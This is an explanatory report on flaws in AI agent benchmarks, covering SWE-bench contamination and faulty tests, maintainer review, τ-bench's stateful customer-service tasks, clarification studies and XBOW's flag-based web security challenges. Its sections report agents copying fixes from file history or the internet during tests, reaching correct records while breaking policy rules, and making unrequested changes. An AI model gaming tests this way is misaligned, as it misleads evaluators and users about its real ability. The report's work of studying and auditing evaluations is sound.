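The probe shows that all three models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training, but not how many points they gained from this. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks that each model could recall, and a model that can reproduce a fix when prompted for it may not have relied on it during the evaluation. OpenAI found signs that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen, because training had given them details that the tests required but the issues didn't mention. It stopped reporting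 scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

### Scores above the ceiling

Other developers kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and 96.0% for Claude Opus 5 in July. A score of 96% means that the model passed 480 of the 500 tasks on average. Even if Opus 5 solved all 418 presumably sound tasks, it must also have passed at least 62 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers considered faulty.

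One possible explanation is that the models remember the fix itself or later versions of the software, as with `edit_only`. But newer models may also be better at working out what a project's maintainers would want, and OpenAI's engineers may have counted some tasks as nearly impossible that were only hard. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to use the agent on private code, where the ability to infer unstated requirements should be useful but remembering Django's history won't help.

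Anthropic has argued that contamination doesn't explain the gains of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 93.9%. According to *SWE-bench*, a page from an outside summary of that model's system card, Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each solution came from memory. It looked for verbatim code and distinctive comments but discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. *Section 6* of the same summary reports that pass rates stayed stable across different thresholds for excluding suspicious solutions.

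That is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against small leaks. Remembering the name of one parameter can be enough to pass a narrow test, and an agent that writes the rest of the code itself can leave little for the screen to detect.

Evaluators could investigate this by scoring the sound and faulty tasks separately. They could also compare pass rates on faulty tasks where the missing detail is easy to guess and on those where it is arbitrary. An agent that passed both kinds equally often would probably be relying on memory. But *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail covering the faults reviewers found, the hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset.

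### SWE-bench Pro and tests that are too lenient

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI, the data company that built SWE-bench Pro, made it harder by using tasks that require larger changes across several files. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI's contamination probe had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

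OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months, when an audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. By the time of the audit, in July 2026, the top score on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task's code and the models' attempts, and a researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

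The audit found many of the same faults again, including narrow and wide tests, now called "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". It also found misleading descriptions. In a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions call for one space but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

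OpenAI also counted tasks as broken if they had what it calls low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and let incomplete work pass. If the sympy task had described all three bugs but tested only one, an agent could have ignored the other two and still gotten full marks. Low-coverage tests therefore raise scores, unlike narrow and wide tests, which fail good work.

The February audit was unlikely to find lenient tests, because it covered only tasks that o3 often failed. The first check of CORE-Bench had the same limitation.

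This also means that subtracting 30% from 100% doesn't give the ceiling for SWE-bench Pro. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, or about 69, and the AI-assisted review chose it in 4.1%, or about 30. Excluding these leaves about 180 tasks in the engineers' count and 170 in the AI-assisted review's that could keep a sound solution from passing. The two reviews differ by 49 tasks on the total, but by only about ten on this narrower count. The table compares the two benchmarks, with ceilings calculated from OpenAI's figures.

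| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro, public set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks that engineers reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | about 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Faulty mainly because tests were too lenient | no separate count | about 30 or 69 |
| Estimated ceiling for sound work | 84% | 75% to 77% |
| Best score cited here | 96.0% | 80.3% |

The best score is above the estimated ceiling on both benchmarks, though by much less on SWE-bench Pro.

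OpenAI had a commercial interest in discrediting SWE-bench Pro. In a June 2026 comparison published by Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. But others had found serious problems too. A contributor to the forum thread *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* had audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, because the issue or the code was ambiguous or the tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names used in the human fix. That range is close to the 23% to 25% implied by OpenAI's reviews once lenient tests are set aside.

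Some agents also found the answers during the test. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from a project's file history. CAIS had documented the same problem in its own runs, and had also found that agents could fetch the repaired code from the internet. It hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that more capable models might find other ways around the test. These exploits resemble the shortcuts in CORE-Bench's logs, except that here the agent can obtain the whole solution.

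Contamination was also a concern. According to Ganhotra, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published the model's SWE-bench Pro score with a note that labs had found evidence of memorization. Developers were thus still publishing headline scores that they knew needed a caveat.

These problems affect rankings as well as absolute scores. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. As on CORE-Bench, the scaffold can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro in the developers' figures, 57.7% to 53.4%, but when CAIS ran both in the same simple scaffold, Opus 4.6 led 56.7% to 50.5%.

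### Asking the maintainers

OpenAI's audits checked whether the tests match the task descriptions. METR applied a more practical standard by asking whether the people who run a project would accept the agent's work. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks.

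The changes came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude. For the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR assumed they would have rejected the rest. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they would for a real contribution, and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They either accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason.

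Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them, and METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this baseline.

For example, suppose an agent passes the automated tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would accept its work on 24%. The adjusted acceptance rate is 24/0.68, or 35%, which leaves a gap of 25 points. Without the adjustment, the gap would be 36 points, but part of it would reflect the reviewers' inconsistency and changing standards.

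Across the five models, the adjusted gap averaged 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were rejected for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. In other cases, the automated tests were too lenient and passed changes that broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem.

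METR's error estimates leave out the uncertainty in the human baseline. That baseline is a 68% acceptance rate on 47 changes, which has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. In the example above, the gap would be about 16 points at the lower end and 30 at the upper end. The gap is substantial in either case, but its size is less certain than the standard error suggests.

The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. Maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks, and they may have recognized some of the human fixes, which would have raised the baseline. METR also made the review easier for the agents by telling maintainers not to hold missing tests against a change.

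One of METR's results seems at odds with OpenAI's audit. Maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a change for only one of the issues. If narrow and wide tests often reject good work, maintainers should have accepted more. However, many of these changes may have been wrong, and OpenAI deliberately chose its tasks from those that a strong model kept failing. The two samples are too different to give a single error rate for the benchmark.

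METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments from a maintainer and revise the work. Better instructions might also fix many of the style problems. The review is evidence that a benchmark score overstates how often an agent's first attempt is ready to use, but it doesn't measure how much work a maintainer would need to do to get an acceptable result.

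The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the 24-point figure may not apply to current models. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores. That difference was not significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

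More recent benchmarks try to build maintainers' standards into the grading. For FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on real changes to their own projects. The grade combines hidden tests with criteria for code quality. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 53.4% on the main set, compared with 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks' tasks differ in difficulty, so this 43-point difference can't be compared directly with METR's gap.

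Opus 5's results on FrontierCode support METR's caveat about instructions. At its highest effort settings, the model lost points for making unrequested improvements. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the task's scope, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks. The scores Anthropic reported come from runs without this instruction.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) addresses the faults in the SWE-bench tests more directly. Working engineers wrote 100 new requests for changes to 87 open-source projects, and the graders check for problems that would make a maintainer refuse to merge a change. Before release, each grader had to give the reference solution full marks and the unchanged code zero. For nearly half of the tasks, the grader also had to correctly classify other prepared solutions, including valid alternatives that a narrow test would reject and lazy attempts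 that a low-coverage test would accept. Pigott has kept 76 of the tasks private to limit contamination.

Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67.3% in November 2026, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 63.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On 80 of the 100 tasks, no model earned full marks in all five of its attempts. The tasks are hard partly because Pigott selected them to be hard for current models. Their reference solutions are also much longer than the human fixes in METR's sample, with a median of 471 changed lines compared with an average of about 17.

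## τ-bench: what tests miss about stateful tasks and ambiguous requests

CORE-Bench and SWE-bench give an agent its full instructions at the start and no further input. A customer service worker has to find out what a customer wants, follow company rules and change records that may be hard to change back. In 2024 Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released τ-bench to test this kind of work (τ, or tau, stands for "tool-agent-user"). τ-bench and its successors resemble an office job more closely than coding tests do. But each task must have exactly one right answer to be graded, which excludes many of the unclear requests that make the job difficult.

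### One customer and one order

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. In each task, a language model plays a customer, following instructions the agent can't see. The agent gets a written policy and tools that read or change the company's database.

In one retail task, the customer is called Mei Davis and wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per order, so Davis can't have both. The hidden instructions tell the model playing Davis to choose whichever saves more money and to ask for both amounts. A successful run could go like this:

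1. Davis asks for the return and the exchange together. The agent finds the account by name and postcode.
2. The agent looks up the order and the prices of other pet beds and chairs. This changes nothing in the database.
3. It explains that only one request is possible, and that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. Davis chooses the return. The agent asks for confirmation, as the policy requires, and calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the credit card for the refund.
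5. The tool changes the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested".
6. After the conversation, the grader compares the whole database with a copy that contains only this return, and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts.

The change in step 5 makes this a stateful task, in which later steps depend on how earlier ones changed the system. The exchange tool accepts only delivered orders, so the agent can no longer exchange anything. Starting with the exchange would have blocked the option that Davis prefers. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in another task. The customer wanted to exchange "a couple of items", and the agent exchanged the first one immediately, which made it impossible to exchange the second.

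A one-shot test could list the prices and the policy and ask which option saves more. τ-bench also tests whether the agent finds the facts, waits to act until it has them all, and follows the rules. It tests rule-following more in airline tasks than in retail tasks. When Yao and colleagues withheld the policy from GPT-4o, its score fell from 33% to 11% on airline tasks but only from 61% to 57% on retail tasks, so most of its retail passes came from common sense.

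### Newer versions and current scores

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom business in which the customer also has tools. The agent has to talk the customer through fixing a phone, and agents scored considerably lower than when they worked alone. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added spoken conversations and a banking setting called τ-Banking.

In τ-Banking, the agent has to search 698 documents for the policy, and it learns of some tools only by reading about them there. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and also asks for a higher credit limit. The policies for these requests interact, so an agent that handles the requests in the wrong order leaves incorrect records.

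The table shows recent top scores. The scores for the three older businesses come from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark with repaired tasks. Yano and colleagues also ran eleven models, none of them Claude, on the English tasks. The banking score comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.

| Business | Tasks | Best score in English | Best score in Japanese, repaired tasks |
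|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 87.3% | 90.7% |
| Retail | 114 | 88.9% | 85.1% |
| Telecom | 114 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Banking | 97 | 51.3% | not included |

Scores on the telecom tasks are close to the ceiling. Banking scores are not, but the leading models are already too close to rank. Qwen3.8 Max scored 51.3%, Grok 4.6 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 50.5%, while chance can shift a score on 97 tasks by about five points. The best score at launch in March was 25.5%. Even when Sierra gave agents the right documents, they passed only about 40% of the tasks, so finding the rules was not the main difficulty.

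### What the final records leave out

An agent can pass a τ-bench task even if it does harm before reaching the correct final state. For example, it might change the wrong customer's address, notice the mistake and change it back. The database would then match the answer key, although a real shop might have sent a parcel to the wrong house in the meantime. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could also get full marks after returning an item without the customer's consent.

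*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the correct final state by breaking mandatory rules. It found violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026). *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 perfect-score runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, these counts mix serious and trivial violations. In the full set of Claude runs, the tool behind *Willful Disobedience* flagged 449 cases in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which breaks the protocol but probably harms nobody.

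The final state is also a poor record of how an agent handles its own mistakes. An agent that repairs a mistake gets the same mark as one that never made it. If the agent can't repair the mistake, as with a premature exchange of Davis's pet bed, it fails whether it admits the problem or tells the customer that everything is fine.

τ-bench also handles one conversation at a time. At a real airline, somebody else may book the last seat while the agent is comparing fares. The telecom tasks add a second person who can change things, but that person is working on the same problem as the agent. Graders can look beyond the final state, as *SABER* (2026) does by judging coding agents on their actions as well as the resulting files. Its test environments still don't fully reproduce systems in which several users have different permissions.

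The customer's goal is fixed in the original tasks, but some newer tasks are less rigid. Partway through a task, customers in *MM-tau-p²* (2026) can correct the agent or add constraints, and a τ-Banking customer may mention a medical emergency. But the τ-Banking grader compares the records with an answer computed in advance (*Learning on the Job*, 2026), so customers can change their requests only in ways the designers planned for.

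### Passing every time

A company that serves thousands of customers needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. The more common pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, which rises as k grows.

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all attempts:

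pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

For example, an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts has a pass^2 of 15/28, or 54%, on that task.

If an agent passes 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it passes eight in a row with probability 0.9^8, or about 43%. But attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike, because some tasks are harder for the agent than others. This correlation raises the figure, and the same 90% average can correspond to very different levels of reliability:

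| How the agent reaches a 90% average | Chance of passing all eight attempts |
|---|---|
| It passes every task 90% of the time | 43% |
| It always passes half of the tasks and passes the rest 80% of the time | 58% |
| It always passes nine tasks in ten and never passes the tenth | 90% |

Real agents' results on repeated attempts at the same task are strongly correlated. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) tested models on 507 business workflows, also graded by the final records. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of single attempts and passed 47.5% of workflows on all 20 attempts. If every workflow had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 0.03%. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, trailed Opus 5 by nine percentage points on single attempts and by 30 on workflows passed in all 20 attempts.

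Concentrated failures are easier to manage than scattered ones because a company that knows which requests its agent gets wrong can send them to staff. Reliability can also improve proportionally faster than the average score. Between March and May 2026, Sierra's best result on τ-Banking rose from 25.5% to 37.4% for single attempts, while the share of tasks passed in all four attempts more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%.

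### Why the tasks need one right answer

Comparing databases is quick and objective, but it works only if every correct conversation ends in the same records. If the instructions didn't specify a preferred payment card, the simulated customer could name a different one each time, and the grader would reject some correct refunds. Yao and colleagues therefore ran an agent on each draft task, read the conversation and rewrote the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. They then ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with few or no successes.

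This is why Mei Davis has such precise preferences. A real customer might ask to return the bottle and exchange the other items, then get annoyed to hear that only one is possible. The agent would have to work out what matters most to that customer, and two good employees might settle on different solutions. Editing the tasks to make τ-bench fair removed this part of the job from the test.

Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were invalid even after earlier revisions. Some were ambiguous because the agent has to pick one of several payment cards with no information about which one the customer wants, so a correct refund passes or fails by luck. An agent that picks between two cards at random passes half of its attempts on average, but it passes eight out of eight only 0.4% of the time. Faults like this distort pass^k even more than the ordinary score.

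GPT-5.6 Sol passed 27.8% of its attempts at six faulty airline tasks and 77.8% after Yano and colleagues repaired them. The repaired tasks were in Japanese, but that can't explain the improvement, because the model did worse in Japanese on the airline tasks that needed no repair. The first version of the benchmark had more faults. Princeton HAL's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies.

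An answer key can also be too narrow, leaving out solutions that the rules allow. Anthropic has described a τ²-bench task in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids this, so the answer key listed a refusal as the correct response. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the ticket to a higher cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight. This was scored as a failure, although the customer got what they wanted. The airline might well consider this a loophole, but the agent had stayed within the written rules.

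τ-bench can also make the opposite and equally serious error of passing an agent that does nothing. In some tasks the agent should refuse the request, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the original airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. GPT-4o, the best agent at the benchmark's release, scored only 35.2% on the airline tasks. An agent that does nothing also behaves the same way every time, so its airline score stays at 38% for any number of attempts.

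Yano and colleagues found another way that failing to respond can raise a model's score. τ-bench's software treated empty replies as technical faults, retried them, and excluded the attempt from the average if the reply was still empty. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 93.3% on airline tasks even though half of its attempts ended in an empty reply. When the researchers counted empty and malformed replies as failures, its score dropped to 28.7%. The correction made little difference for the strongest models.

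### Whether agents ask or guess

Several research groups have reintroduced ambiguity by removing details from clear tasks. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 such variants from three benchmarks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. One of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, tests how well agents use many different software tools. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of 100 MCP-Atlas variants, compared with 100% when the instructions were complete. Its success rate on the variants rose to 78% when it had the question tool.

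Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. GPT-5.2 used the tool in 97% of its attempts on these tasks and rose from 42% to 74%. Gemini 3 Flash used it in 50% and rose from 44% to 65%, and on coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro it never asked. Asking more isn't always better, since each question interrupts the user. A judge model found unnecessary questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions.

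Results on clarification also depend partly on how the agent is prompted. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was busy but available, it asked 241 questions across 300 attempts. When they described a very busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details, it asked 124, and the benefit from asking fell from 24 points to 17.

In a larger experiment, *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and the other six had ambiguous or missing information about the goal, the context or the constraints. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every version three times, for 20,160 runs in all. With complete instructions, agents succeeded 76.5% of the time. The table shows their success rates with incomplete instructions, and Huang and colleagues' estimates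 of what those rates would have been if someone had answered the agents' questions.

| What was unclear | Ambiguous | Ambiguous, questions answered | Missing | Missing, questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 31.6% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 34.4% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When instructions were incomplete, agents mostly guessed instead of asking. In three of the scaffolds, they asked a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of these runs, and in the fourth, in 26.6%. These rates are far below those in Pu and colleagues' study, perhaps because it gave agents a dedicated tool for asking.

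The zero for missing constraints should be interpreted cautiously because the grader enforced restrictions that nobody had told the agents about. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with complete instructions. The test isn't meaningless, since an experienced employee might suspect that a file of passwords is off limits, but it penalizes agents for a reasonable reading of their instructions.

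The scores for unclear goals are low partly because nobody answered the agents' questions. If an agent stopped to ask what the user wanted, the grader counted the task as unfinished. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This assumes that the user answers fully and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start.

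With that adjustment, a missing goal does less damage than an ambiguous one, because agents are more likely to detect that something is missing. Pu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in tests with Gemini 3 Flash. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led to confident wrong assumptions, while deleting the detail could make the gap easier to detect.

Asking too few questions also leads to worse results in longer projects. In Sierra's *Hyper-τ-bench*, released in September 2026, an agent has to build a customer-service agent from a company's records and can message a simulated client at any time. Some tasks had 20 to 25 requirements that only the client knew, yet no agent asked more than four questions. On tasks that an engineer's builds handled almost perfectly, agents that asked nothing produced systems with a 5% pass rate, compared with 15% after one question and 25% after two. The agents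 that asked may also have been more careful in other ways, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. Overall, the best agent's systems passed 23.9% of the tests, while reference systems built with an expert passed 82.2%.

A fair benchmark should reward useful questions and penalize needless ones. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, which penalizes both asking too much and failing to ask when necessary. A benchmark can also leave the request incomplete and have experts decide what a good answer should contain. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 tax assignments, a client asks whether to sell a flat in October 2026 or January 2027. Either date preserves a tax break, but the client would lose it if the sale were delayed past August 2027. An adviser should mention this deadline without being asked. OpenAI's Astra missed it in all five attempts and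 Claude Opus caught it in all five, another example of correlation between a model's attempts at the same task.

The best model passed 10.8% of the tax assignments, meaning it met at least 95% of the experts' criteria on each. Such criteria can accept different reports, but they still depend on what a few experts consider essential.

### How much of real work agent benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with a US government database of 1,016 occupations. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to fields of work and to skills, and agreed with human annotators about 90% of the time on 90 examples.

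Most of the tasks belong to computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Other fields receive little attention even though much of their work happens on computers:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. They largely omit dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. The study somewhat understates the coverage of customer service because τ-bench is not among its 43 benchmarks.

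Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results. Management tasks often have neither. Agents may also be weakest in the neglected areas. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 benchmarks and found that tests of calling software functions are largely saturated, while tests of professional office work remain the hardest group.

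The 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the fields and 85.4% of the skills in Wang and colleagues' classification. These figures are generous, because a field or skill counts as covered if even one task matches it.

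## Web security tests: from full marks to contests with human researchers

Security testers avoid much of τ-bench's trouble with ambiguous answers by hiding a secret string, called a flag, inside a vulnerable application and checking whether the agent can retrieve it. XBOW, which sells AI agents for security testing, built a suite of 104 such web challenges in 2024. By mid-2026 several products had captured all or nearly all of the flags, and one vendor, FireCompass, had moved on to contests between its agents and its own researchers.

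### Forty hours and 28 minutes

Penetration testers attack a company's systems with its permission and report the weaknesses they find. XBOW wanted to compare its system with human testers on problems that no AI model could have seen in training. Waisman (2024) explains in *XBOW validation benchmarks* that the company gave several testing firms a list of types of weakness and let them design the challenges. The firms built 104 small web applications, each with a flag that an attacker can reach only by exploiting a weakness.

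The new challenges also helped check for memorization. XBOW (2024) reported that its system solved 75% of 543 existing training exercises and 85% of the new challenges. If it had mainly been recalling published solutions, it should have done worse on the new ones, although the two sets may differ in difficulty.

XBOW then hired five testers, ranging from junior to principal, and gave them 40 hours to solve as many challenges as they could. The principal tester, Federico Muttis, had more than 20 years of experience and solved 85%. A staff tester, the next rank down, solved 59%. Together, the five solved 87.5%. XBOW's system matched Muttis's 85% in 28 minutes. Muttis did better than the system on the hardest challenges, but the system beat all five people on the easy and medium ones.

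The time limit makes the human scores hard to interpret. Forty hours for 104 challenges is about 23 minutes each, so the testers may have missed some they could have solved with more time. The system took 28 minutes, or about 16 seconds per challenge, so it presumably worked on many at once. The comparison is good evidence that the system was faster but weaker evidence that it was as skilled as Muttis.

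XBOW noted at the time that the setting was controlled. In March 2026, however, XBOW (2026) wrote that it had matched a principal tester's "40-hour manual assessment". Muttis had collected flags from practice applications, which involves only part of the work of assessing a customer's system.

XBOW published the suite in September 2024 with a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that helps AI developers find the files and keep them out of training data.

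### What a captured flag proves

Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, describe a typical scoring procedure:

1. The software starts one challenge in an isolated container and plants a new random flag.
2. The agent gets the application's web address and a spending limit.
3. When the agent stops, the software searches the record of its run for the flag.

Nobody has to judge the agent's work. *CWE-bench* (2026) calls this kind of success "self-certifying", because an agent that has the flag must have gotten in. Any route to the flag counts, so the grader can't reject an unusual solution as SWE-bench's narrow tests do. Defensive work is harder to grade, because a repair may block the known attack but still allow variants of it, or may simply disable the feature.

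The random flag matters because agents can memorize fixed ones. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a study that found 71 cases in which agents recalled a flag from training data instead of solving the challenge. A new flag prevents this, but a model may still remember how a public challenge works.

Flag challenges also leave out much of a tester's job, starting with deciding where to look. The survey points out that they usually present a single target with no active defences, whereas a real attacker first has to find a vulnerable machine.

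An agent in a flag challenge also knows that a weakness exists, so it can keep trying until it succeeds. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), these challenges are solvable by design, while a real system may have no exploitable weakness. Someone testing a real system has to notice that something is wrong without being told, and has to decide when to stop.

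Other tests suggest that noticing a weakness is the harder part. The survey reports that GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known weaknesses when it had their descriptions and 7% when it didn't. GPT-4 is an old model, but a similar gap appears in CyberGym-E2E, a newer set of 920 tasks. Agents completed 7.6% of the tasks when they had to discover a weakness, demonstrate it and repair it, but 82.3% when they only had to write the repair.

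Business logic flaws get little coverage, with only seven of XBOW's 104 challenges carrying this label. These flaws are weaknesses in what an application allows, such as letting a customer collect the same refund twice. Recognizing one requires knowing what the business intended.

Flag scoring also ignores false positives, which are reported weaknesses that don't exist. An agent that captures the flag and reports 50 false positives gets the same mark as one that only captures the flag, even though a customer would have to pay someone to check all 50.

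### From 85% to full marks

Much of the later rise in scores came from better general-purpose models. Dhakal and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex on the suite without adding security software. Codex averaged 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. Adding security instructions to the GPT-5 version lowered its score.

Specialized software seemed to help when the model stayed the same. With GPT-5, MAPTA, a system of several cooperating agents, scored 76.9%, 9.6 points more than Codex. But switching Codex from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 added 12.5 points. A vendor's score therefore depends heavily on which model was available when the vendor ran the test.

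The set of challenges an agent solves also varies between runs. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, but only 59 in both. With GPT-5.5, it solved 96 in each pass, 93 of them in both, for a total of 99 different challenges.

Vendors have published higher scores under different conditions. Shannon's developers gave their agent the source code, which the 2024 testers did not have, and ran it on an edited copy of the suite without hints. BoxPwnr's score, listed in pwnkit's *XBOW Analysis*, combines the successes of about ten configurations. Assail's *Predator* (2026) gives three different percentages for one product. FireCompass reached full marks by retrying the four challenges its agent had failed.

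| Product | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | 81.7% | One attempt at all 104 challenges |
| Predator | 97.7% | The same attempt, counting only the 87 challenges that ran properly |
| Predator | 92.3% | Any success in any run |
| Shannon | 96.2% | Source code provided, edited copy |
| BoxPwnr | 97.1% | Any success by about ten configurations (best single model: 81.7%) |
| FireCompass | 96.2% | First attempt |
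| FireCompass | 100% | After retrying four challenges |

A score that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is a form of pass@k, so retries can raise it a lot. An agent with a 40% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

The suite has also decayed. In April 2026, the developers of pwnkit, a competing product, tried to run the original files and found that 39 of the 104 challenges no longer built, mostly because an outside software archive had moved. Their *how to read an ai pentest benchmark leaderboard* (2026) reports that pwnkit's agent captured 45 flags, which is 43% of the full suite or 69% of the challenges that still built. On a repaired copy, the agent captured 87.5% of the flags, but this figure combines 74 runs, so the repairs account for only part of the difference.

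Most repairs change only the installation files, but some vendors also remove hints or rename parts of the code. Two products' scores on "the XBOW suite" may therefore come from different tests.

Even under identical conditions, the suite could hardly rank the leading agents, because one that captures all 104 flags and one that captures 100 differ on too few challenges to show which is better.

### Tuning an agent to the test

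Some vendors adapted their products to the suite. In *Mako*, Narisetty and Kore (2026) report that the agent from their company, LaunchSafe, captured all 104 flags. Whenever the system failed a challenge, it diagnosed the failure, built or improved a tool, and tried again. It built or improved about 50 tools during the test.

The median number of steps per challenge was 7.5 for the easiest group and only 2 for the hardest, because the hardest challenges had tools made for their type of vulnerability. Narisetty and Kore take this as evidence that agents lack tools more than reasoning ability. It could equally mean that the system had been fitted to these particular challenges. The researchers designed the tools to be general, but they don't claim that the system would solve arbitrary new targets, and only tests on new targets could settle the question.

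*We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* describes how Cobalt, a vendor with a similar score, adjusted its agents' instructions and specializations until they captured 103 of the 104 flags. As their scores on this and other practice applications rose, the agents got worse at testing real applications, and Cobalt shelved the tuned version.

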